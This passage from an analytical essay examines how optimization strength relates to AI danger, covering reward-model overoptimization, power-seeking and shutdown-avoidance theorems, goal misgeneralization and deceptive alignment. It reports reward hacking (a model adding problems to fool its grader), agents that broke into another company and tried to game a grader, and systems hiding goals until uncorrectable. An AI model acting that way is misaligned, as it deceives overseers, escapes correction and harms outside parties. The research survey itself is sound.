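Direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model directly on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model, produce similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the share of comparisons won, as judged by GPT-4, in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula,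 so the general shape of the curves is better established than either formula.

### Drawing more answers at run time

Many developers now improve a model's answers by generating several when the model is used and choosing among them. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising.

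Khalaf and colleagues' theorem is supposed to show that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. It could therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall "inevitable", but by their own account it is only one of these four possibilities.

The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose answers earn a true reward of 1 if their proxy score is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-6 then earns 0.93 on average, best-of-500 earns 0.06 and best-of-100,000 earns almost 1, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if the average quality of answers has at most one peak as the proxy score increases, which may often be true in practice.

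A proxy can be inaccurate without causing the fall in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always adds the same constant to the true reward. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so choosing from more answers never lowers the true reward. The fall depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimization selects.

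Harmful errors do occur in practice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as best-of-n drew more answers. With a more cautious selection rule, accuracy kept rising. Khalaf and colleagues propose tuning the number of draws to stop at the threshold, but their method needs true scores for a sample of answers.

### Training for longer

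Some recent experiments track the true reward as reinforcement learning continues. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model earned reward for meeting lists of written criteria. On a different set of medical questions, its gold score (the measure of true reward) peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

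Gold reward sometimes levels off instead of collapsing. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found this pattern, even though between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The experiment used two gold models from different families and a judge from a third family, so the result depends less on one model's quirks.

Other runs fail almost completely. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model that learned to add another problem to its answer. The reward model then graded the added problem instead of the real one. The training reward reached its maximum while accuracy on test problems was close to zero.

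Models also differ in whether they find such tricks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed coding reward during reinforcement learning. The researchers then took models that had not exploited it and fine-tuned them on data containing some examples of cheating. These models learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps, and two of them cheated more than 96% of the time. All the models faced the same flawed reward, so the amount of further training can't explain the difference, and what a model had learned earlier mattered more.

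Developers often try to prevent these failures by retraining the reward model on fresh judgements. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this helps. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and each round starts afresh with the same α and β, the final gold score is higher by β × d × ln k than with a single round, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. They did not test this prediction, but a 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

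The benefit of retraining a proxy may also wear off quickly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to predict an expert model's numerical scores and updated it during the run. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again, but the language model over-optimized it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was much more robust.

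Longer training doesn't always cause harm. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts, with a reward based on a structured comparison instead of a neural network's score. Doubling the training to 2,000 steps lowered an independent judge's score only from 3.6 to 3.5. Since one reward fails within 200 steps and another still works after 2,000, the number of steps is no better than KL divergence as a common measure of optimization.

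### What a falling score measures

Each of these experiments can show that harder optimization lowered the chosen true reward in one setup. But the gold score comes from a model, which can make the same errors as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train their language model directly on their gold model, which has 8 billion parameters, because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too. So a gold score that keeps rising is weak evidence that people would like the results.

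A falling gold score also doesn't necessarily mean harm. When the riddle's answer changed from a sponge to a tornado, the score fell by 0.82 without harming anyone. In the glucose simulator, the true reward does measure risk to health, so the drop to −599,000 would be dangerous if a real patient depended on the program. We can't rank systems by how far their scores fell, because these two numbers have different units, and even two language model experiments with different gold models don't share a scale.

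These curves are even harder to apply to the most capable commercial models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that developers keep the training methods for those models private, so outside researchers can't isolate the effect of optimizing a reward. The paper trains smaller, open models instead. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for more capable systems, because future systems might be able to manipulate the reward model deliberately. The models they tested were too weak to do so.

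## Do generality, scope and horizon change the danger at equal strength?

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Suppose only one of them is good, and an engine finds it 40 times in a row. Relative to random legal moves, the engine scores log₂ 35 = 5.13 bits per move and about 205 bits for the game, but it endangers nobody. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes a contrasting case in which a single switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows its position. If both positions are equally likely, forcing the switch into the safe one scores 1 bit. Somebody who wanted to destroy the world would also score 1 bit by forcing it into the other.

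A limit on the score would therefore block the chess engine but allow the switch that ends the world. These two cases differ in too many ways to show what makes the switch dangerous, so it helps to hold strength fixed and change one property at a time. The score leaves out three such properties. Generality is the range of goals and environments in which a system keeps its strength. Scope is what the goal concerns and what the system can reach. Horizon is how far into the future the system considers consequences when it makes choices.

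### Strength on one task and on many

Yudkowsky describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he told Hanson that he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in one arbitrary domain. Another reader pointed out that domains differ in how much skill can achieve. Nobody can steer a fair roulette wheel, a blackjack player can improve the odds slightly, and a chess player can largely decide the result. A high score therefore depends partly on the domain.

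Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, tried to measure strength across all domains at once. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment replies with an observation and a reward. The environment decides what earns a reward, so each environment comes with its own goal. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent's intelligence is then

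Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ that a program can simulate

Here V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. The weights come from a universal prior over environments instead of policies. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because intelligence tests do something similar. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the more complicated formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers and then gives 58.

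Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but if the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A simple learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of which actions earned rewards in which situations, takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. In almost every environment, this program earns more than an agent that always acts at random.

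Legg and Hutter accepted that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine, the abstract computer that runs the programs, but they expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that someone can build a reference machine that makes any chosen environment decide the score.

To do this for chess, we let the one-digit program "1" produce chess, which gives chess a weight of 1/2. Programs that start with one to 20 zeros and then a 1 produce nothing. If a program starts with 21 zeros, the digits after them run on an ordinary machine. All other environments then have a total weight of less than one in a million. Deep Blue's score is about half its reward at chess, so it beats any general agent that plays chess noticeably worse.

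Hibbard also questioned the preference for short programs. Shorter programs are better as answers, but here the programs are the environments that test an agent, and longer ones can be harder. He therefore considered a finite set of environments, where harder ones can be given any weight. But if all environments of the same size count equally and none ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score. With rewards of 0 and 1, Deep Blue, a person and a random agent would all score one half. For every environment that rewards a particular action at a particular point, there is an otherwise identical one that doesn't, so past experience doesn't help an agent predict future rewards.

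A useful measure of generality must therefore favour environments where the past helps predict the future. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which would make them more like the physical world. A measure of danger needs an even narrower choice of environments. A system that was excellent at breaking into computers but useless at everything else would get a tiny score on Legg and Hutter's measure, as Deep Blue does, but it could do a lot of damage.

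Generality is therefore not necessary for danger, but it adds to the danger at equal strength. Suppose a plan has five steps, each needing a different skill, and a random attempt at any step succeeds one time in 1,024. A general system that always succeeds at every step and a specialist that always succeeds at only one both score 10 bits on a test of the skill they share. The general system always completes the plan, while the specialist, acting at random on the other four steps, completes it about once in a trillion attempts.

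A general system can also get around obstacles in ways its designers didn't test. A scheduling program that can only rearrange deliveries has to accept a warehouse's opening hours, while one that can also write persuasive messages might get the manager to change them.

### Strength that varies with the goal

Hubinger designed his quantilizer score to test whether a training method works better for some goals than others. We train a separate system for each goal in a chosen set and score the results. The standard deviation of the scores shows how uneven the method is. Each score measures how rarely a random choice would do as well, so we can compare easy goals with hard ones.

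Suppose two training methods produce these scores, in bits:

| Goal | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a company's earnings | 15 | 10 |
| Shorten delivery times | 14 | 10 |
| Keep customers satisfied | 7 | 10 |
| Leave the public better off | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 | 0 |

The two methods are equally strong on average. But Method A produces one system whose plans for earnings are as good as a random pick from the best 1 in 33,000, and another whose plans for the public good are only as good as a random pick from the best 1 in 16.

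This unevenness can cause harm even if every system tries to do what its owner wants. Hubinger's example is Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who presumably wants the company to make money but also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. Suppose an AI system tries to do whatever he tells it. Training works better for goals that are easy to measure, so the system is much better at making money than at improving the world. He might give it a lot of influence because it earns so much, and not notice that his other values are losing out. Competition with companies that use similar systems might also force him to give it that influence.

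Small differences can add up over time, even if nobody disobeys an instruction. If the resources devoted to making money grow by 20% a year and those devoted to everything else by 2%, an equal split becomes 84% to 16% after ten years.

Hubinger's test is hardest to apply to goals like the public good, where it matters most. Scoring a system on that goal requires ranking outcomes by how good they are for the public, and training serves the goal badly precisely because we can't easily do that. The result also depends on which goals are in the set, so a method could score evenly just because the set contained only goals that are easy to measure. Evenness doesn't make a system safe either, since Method B would help a fraudster as effectively as a hospital. Nor does evenness cover how easily someone can switch a finished system to a new goal, as retargetability does.

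### What a goal concerns and what a system can reach

The chess engine's goal concerns a board, and its moves affect only that board. The machine that keeps a coin from landing heads also has a narrow goal, but it can vaporize the coin and enclose a star. An AI system on an unconnected disk can't affect anything, even if its goal concerns the whole world. The danger in these cases depends mostly on what the system can affect, not on how much of the world its goal concerns.

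A narrow goal can make wide reach more dangerous. In Yudkowsky's example, forcing the switch into a known position removes one bit of disorder from it. Under the second law of thermodynamics, that disorder has to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat that escapes into space. Nobody minds, because people care about the switch and not the photon. Yudkowsky argues that optimization is possible only because preferences divide the world into things that matter and things that don't. For a system with a narrow goal, almost everything falls in the second group, including things that people care about.

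Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares described a similar problem in a 2015 model, which Thorstad (2024) explains and criticises in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In their example, the universe consists of regions, and each region is a row of bits. A 1 is an unspent resource, a 0 is a spent one, and an X is a ruined one. An agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and it can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but 1s count for more in some regions than in others.

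Suppose there are two regions, a workshop and a town, each with 500 ones, which stand for resources, and 500 zeros. The agent gives the workshop a weight of 1 and the town a weight of 0. If it can act only in the workshop, it has nothing to gain, because it must turn an existing 1 into a 0 for every new 1 it makes. If it can also act in the town, it turns all 500 of the town's ones into zeros and fills the workshop with 1,000 ones. The agent has the same goal in both cases but a wider reach in the second.

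The agent would still strip the town if the town's weight were one half, since it would lose 250 and gain 500. If both weights were 1, it would have no reason to move anything, and if the town's weight were 2, it would strip the workshop to supply the town. Thorstad therefore objects that the designers can prevent the harm by giving people's region a high weight. He finds it unsurprising that an agent that cares nothing for people would treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little for them.

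The objection works in a model with two regions. A real designer would have to assign suitable weights to everything people care about outside the task, and Marklund and colleagues' estimates suggest that this could take an enormous amount of information. Limiting the agent's reach takes much less information, because an agent that can't leave the workshop won't affect the town, whatever its weights are.

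But designers may not know how far a system can reach. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems went beyond their task and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. METR, a research nonprofit, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, though OpenAI limited the inquiry to a single week. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated effort over several days. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to learn how to get the automated grader to accept their answers. OpenAI's own report, quoted in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

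The agents' task was as narrow as a chess engine's. If OpenAI had managed to confine them, they might have scored about as well on the test problems without harming another company. Their score doesn't measure whose computers they can reach.

### How far ahead a system looks

Researchers usually describe a system's horizon with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts γ^t times as much as a reward now, so a higher γ means a longer horizon. With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.003% of its value. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 37%.

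The same behaviour can score well or badly depending on the discount rate, γ. In Legg and Hutter's example, an agent chooses 0 or 1 each turn and receives that number as its reward. One agent chooses at random. Another chooses 0 for the first 100 turns, then 1 until turn 5,000, then at random. The random agent does better if γ is below about 0.993, and the other agent does better above that. Legg and Hutter wanted a single score that didn't depend on γ, so they capped the total reward in each environment and let the environments determine how much early and late rewards count. As a result, their score doesn't measure how far ahead an agent looks.

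In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues listed a long horizon as one of the conditions for deceptive alignment, in which a system has a different goal from the one in training but behaves as its trainers want so that they don't change its goal. The system must understand that training is selecting it and expect the threat of modification to end. Its goal must also extend beyond the next updates to its weights, because otherwise it would gain nothing by protecting that goal.

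Suppose a system can pursue its own goal now for a reward of 1, after which training corrects it and it earns nothing more, or it can behave well for 100 steps and then earn 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of γ, waiting is worth γ^100/(1 − γ), which is about 0.0003 for γ = 0.9 and 37 for γ = 0.99. Waiting is better when γ is above about 0.967. A system with a short horizon therefore misbehaves immediately, when its developers can still notice and correct it, while an equally strong system with a long horizon waits until they can no longer do so.

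METR's "time horizon" for an AI model is the length of the tasks that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. This is different from how far into the future a system's goals extend. A model with a time horizon of ten hours might finish a long programming job and give no weight to anything that happens afterwards, while a system with a goal about the next century might fail at every task longer than a minute. The two are related, since a system needs to complete long tasks to pursue a distant goal effectively. Training on longer tasks may also lead a system to give more weight to later consequences, but METR's figure doesn't measure that weight.

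### Discounting in the power-seeking theorems

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, and turns the whole planet into computers to do it. Sceptics reply that people who worry about this attribute human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by proving how optimal agents behave for most goals.

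The theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward in each state, set by a reward function. Every agent in the theorems follows an optimal policy, which earns the most discounted reward possible, so it is as strong as it can be for its own goal and discount rate.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

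POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)] over reward functions

V*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward an agent can earn starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of a shutdown state that the agent can never leave is 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

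They define "most goals" by taking a reward function and shuffling which state gets which reward. An action tends to be optimal if it is better than the alternative in at least as many of the shuffled versions as it is worse. For example, suppose the right-hand room offers an exact copy of the options in the left-hand room, plus some others. For any reward function that makes the left room better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the right room better. So the left room can't be better in more of the shuffled versions than the right room.

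A simple example shows the effect of the discount rate. Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a corridor that leads to n rooms, and then stay in one of them. Each state, including shutdown, has a random reward between 0 and 1. On average per step, shutting down is worth its own reward, while continuing is worth (1 − γ) times the corridor's reward plus γ times the best room's reward. The corridor's reward averages 1/2 and the best room's averages n/(n + 1), so shutting down is the best plan with probability

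(1 − γ)/2 + γ/(n + 1)

| Rooms | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 29.5% | 13.2% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 25.0% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

With 1,000 rooms there are 1,001 possible plans. If the baseline picks one at random, a robot that always chooses the best plan scores about 10 bits at every discount rate. But robots with the shortest horizon accept shutdown half the time, while those with the longest accept it one time in 1,001. The number of rooms also matters, because a robot with only one alternative to shutdown has no general reason to avoid it, however long its horizon.

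Turner and colleagues' main results on shutdown apply only when γ = 1, where an agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. Optimal agents then tend not to end up in any one state if they could stay in several others. Shutdown is a state an agent can never leave, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual points.

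They also proved results for every discount rate, but these require one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, which they admit is hard to satisfy. They only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others. In one of their examples, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over goals, and a few goals that benefit greatly can raise the average.

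### Objections to counting goals

The shutdown result does not hold for every discount rate, although Thorstad presents it as if it did. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can shut down, enter a left-hand room or enter a right-hand room. The left-hand room has an entrance, a place where the agent can stay and a place it has to leave after each visit. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0 and every other state gives 1.

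Shutting down is better than going left if the 0 is at the left room's entrance or at the place where the agent can stay. Going left is better only if the 0 is at shutdown. With any discount rate between 0 and 1, shutdown is therefore better in more of the shuffled versions. With γ = 1, the two options tie, because the agent passes through the entrance only once and the reward there stops mattering. The result therefore requires the long horizon.

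Thorstad's main objections concern the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the robot's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", 2,000 connected states that the robot can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. With 1,000 rooms and γ = 1, the best state is now in Dreamland two thirds of the time, whereas the robot accepted shutdown only 0.1% of the time. Thorstad argues that either possible response weakens the theorem. If a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same, then counting states doesn't show how it would treat shutdown either. If it would really prefer Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

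The objection is strong, and it resembles the problem with the printer, where allowing more digits doubled the score although the task stayed the same. But it doesn't remove every reason to avoid shutdown. In Thorstad's model nobody can interrupt Dreamland, but in reality somebody could turn off the computer that runs it. An agent that cared about the dreams far into the future would still have a reason to prevent that, because of its long horizon and not because of the number of states.

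Thorstad also objects that designers don't choose reward functions at random. A person who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would make one of the harmful acts the best, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say this may be hard. Their theorems don't show how often designers fail.

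Even an agent that avoids shutdown might not try to take control of humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To establish that AI systems are likely to disempower people, someone would have to show that the systems would pursue power almost no matter how much this harmed others. He also doubts that simple reinforcement learning models can represent a system clever enough to take over the world.

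Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated in a 2022 paper that training with different rewards would give advanced systems different internal goals, so that most settings would still produce power-seeking. Thorstad objects that this needs a separate argument, which the theorems don't provide.

### Power when only the final outcome counts

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) leaves out discounting. His agents make a series of choices that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, and they maximize the expected utility of that outcome. He assumes we know nothing about their goals except that they aren't indifferent between all outcomes. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

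If one option lets an agent do everything another option allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival gives an agent more power in this sense. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, and a surviving agent could get nearly the same result by doing nothing, but it usually has other possibilities as well.

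Real options are rarely so easy to compare. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each.

| Agent's goal | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
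| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We can't tell which option a typical agent would choose without knowing how many agents are easy to please. Tarsney uses this example to prove that any ranking of situations by power that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose must leave some pairs of situations unranked.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can expect more utility from anything else. Suppose the ten outcomes are equally likely without it, and a failed attempt to get it leads to an outcome worth 0. The agent that is hard to please would accept up to a 90% chance of failure, and the one that is easy to please only up to 10%. Absolute power is an idealization, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

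His result also doesn't imply that agents who seek power must take it from others. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Tarsney therefore thinks the argument applies mainly to AI systems that have a realistic chance of near-total control. In a world with many competing powers, where seeking control is risky and means giving up other things, the argument predicts little about what AI systems will do. If so, a system's reach affects how it is likely to behave as well as how much damage it can do. Two systems with the same goal, long horizon and score in bits may act very differently if only one of them has a chance of taking control.

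## Why does a strength score miss a wrongly learned goal?

In most of the comparisons so far, we assumed that we know what a system is trying to achieve. We need to know this to measure its optimization power, because the score is based on how the system ranks outcomes. The developers of a trained system can use the ranking they trained it on, but the system may have learned a different one. Inner alignment is about whether it did, so developers who don't know whether a system is inner aligned also don't know which ranking to use.

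### The red door in bits

The maze example from Hubinger and colleagues is easy to score in bits. Suppose an agent can reach 16 spots in a maze, and an aimless agent would be equally likely to end up at any of them. In training, one spot has a red door. Reaching it achieves both "reach a door" and "reach something red", and no other spot achieves either, so success is worth 4 bits for either goal. Developers then put the agent in a maze with a blue door at one spot and a red object that isn't a door at another.

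| Agent | Maze | Bits for "reach a door" | Bits for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks doors | Training | 4 | 4 |
| Seeks red things | Training | 4 | 4 |
| Seeks doors | Test | 4 | 0 |
| Seeks red things | Test | 0 | 4 |
| Aimless, on average | Either | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent that seeks red things crosses the test maze as skilfully as before. A developer who measures only the intended goal sees a score slightly below the aimless agent's average, and might conclude that the red-seeking agent is too weak to worry about. KL divergence doesn't distinguish the two trained agents either, since it is 4 bits for both of them in both mazes.

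Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not in every situation it may meet later. The two agents get the same score however many mazes with red doors the developers add. If 2% of the training mazes had a blue door and a separate red object, the agent that seeks red things would average 3.92 bits instead of 4. The gap is easy to overlook, but training can act on it.

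### Agents that kept their skills

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

One experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Agents did far better if 2% of their training levels had a randomly placed coin.

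An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens, and their agents hit the coin more often than estimated. This doesn't show that the agents had learned to seek the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps and suggests that its small advantage, 3.63%, may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

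In a second game, a maze, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice counts as a mistake until someone specifies whether the goal was the colour or the shape, and the training reward did not distinguish the two.

A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, which requires keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

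To distinguish these failures from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' formula for the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. They applied it to paths through a small grid. A path to the goal's old location and a path to its new one each had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and got lost elsewhere, the probability was about 7%. The formula therefore separates capable systems from incapable ones, but the reward is needed to tell which capable systems went to the wrong place.

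*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added five examples, including one the researchers had not set up to produce the effect. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner often showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following and collecting penalties, although it could see them, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

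Suppose there are five spheres, which can be visited in 120 orders. If no two orders are equally good, a random order averages 1.4 bits for the intended goal. An agent that copies its partner through the worst order scores 0 for that goal, but 6.9 bits for the goal "copy your partner". Yudkowsky's score is never negative, so it can't distinguish an agent that failed once by bad luck from one that steers toward the worst result every time. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which would score low for both goals.

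Language models can make a similar mistake without any further training. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asks for two unknown values before calculating an answer. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of these examples were designed to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples don't show how common it is. Langosco and colleagues note that their agents are not evidence of mesa-optimization, since an agent can pursue the wrong goal without searching when it runs.

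*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored each trained policy on the true goal and on a proxy goal that the researchers never used in training. In levels where the two goals conflict, the worse a policy scored on the true goal, the better it scored on the proxy, so policies that failed at the intended task were capably pursuing the proxy instead. Scoring both goals is the clearest way to use scores to detect a wrongly learned goal, but it requires someone to have guessed the proxy.

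*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem, goal drift, in which a language-model agent's temporary subgoal takes over from its task. In a team of agents, one might put its own role, such as checking answers, ahead of the team's goal. The main harm the paper describes is wasted effort, which is much milder than following a partner into every penalty.

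Better feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system trained on labels that are always correct. It might learn to give the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on code written to fool the engineer.

### The same error every time, or a different one

The agents in these games failed consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models fail in the same way or whether their errors vary from one attempt to the next. They ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

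error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the error from differences between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance, and it is 0 if the model always fails in the same way.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks included difficult science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. Errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

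Larger Qwen3 models had more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably. They conclude that failures of future systems on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent by reducing variance without affecting bias, and allowing more reasoning helped slightly in all models but Sonnet 4.

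The idea comes from an earlier survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a coauthor of the new paper. He asked one group of scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explains their behaviour. The more intelligent ones ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he called the survey a pilot.

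In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the measure is a ratio, so it can be close to 1 for a system that hardly ever fails, such as one with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be a better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would be inconsistent between copies and over time.

A model can have high error-incoherence even if all its failures are sabotage. Suppose its code fails one particular test in a share p of its runs, and we score a failure as an error of 1. The average error is p, of which p² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance, so the error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 1 − p. If the code fails once in 1,000 runs, bias² is 0.000001, the variance is about 0.001 and the error-incoherence is 99.9%. Those failures could be random slips, or they could all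 be the same act of sabotage. Thirty attempts would also have only a 3% chance of including a failure.

Another reader pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors chooses each option a third of the time, and a measure that treats variation between attempts as noise would misjudge this strategy. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between short and long attempts. A longer chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers, whichever model produces it, and the result would then reflect the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

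One of the researchers accepted part of this criticism and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in Hägele and colleagues' blog post about the work, but defended the paper and the use of measured trends to predict how more capable systems will fail.

A commenter defended the approach by citing the CoinRun agent. The commenter argued that we should expect a very capable system with one wrong goal to fail the same way each time, as that agent did by running to the right, so varied errors are evidence against such a goal. This is reasonable if the goal shows up during testing. RobertM replied that a deceptive system would look friendly and "incoherent" in those tests. Sohl-Dickstein classifies deception as bias, because a deceptive system consistently achieves an outcome nobody wanted. Both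 can be right, because the wrong goal would count as bias only if the tests included the moment when the system acts on it, and until then only its ordinary mistakes would appear.

### Doing badly on purpose

A deceptively aligned system hides its goal until its developers can no longer correct it. Shah and colleagues point out that in training it behaves exactly like a system that does what its developers intended, so the developers can't tell from training scores which of the two they have.

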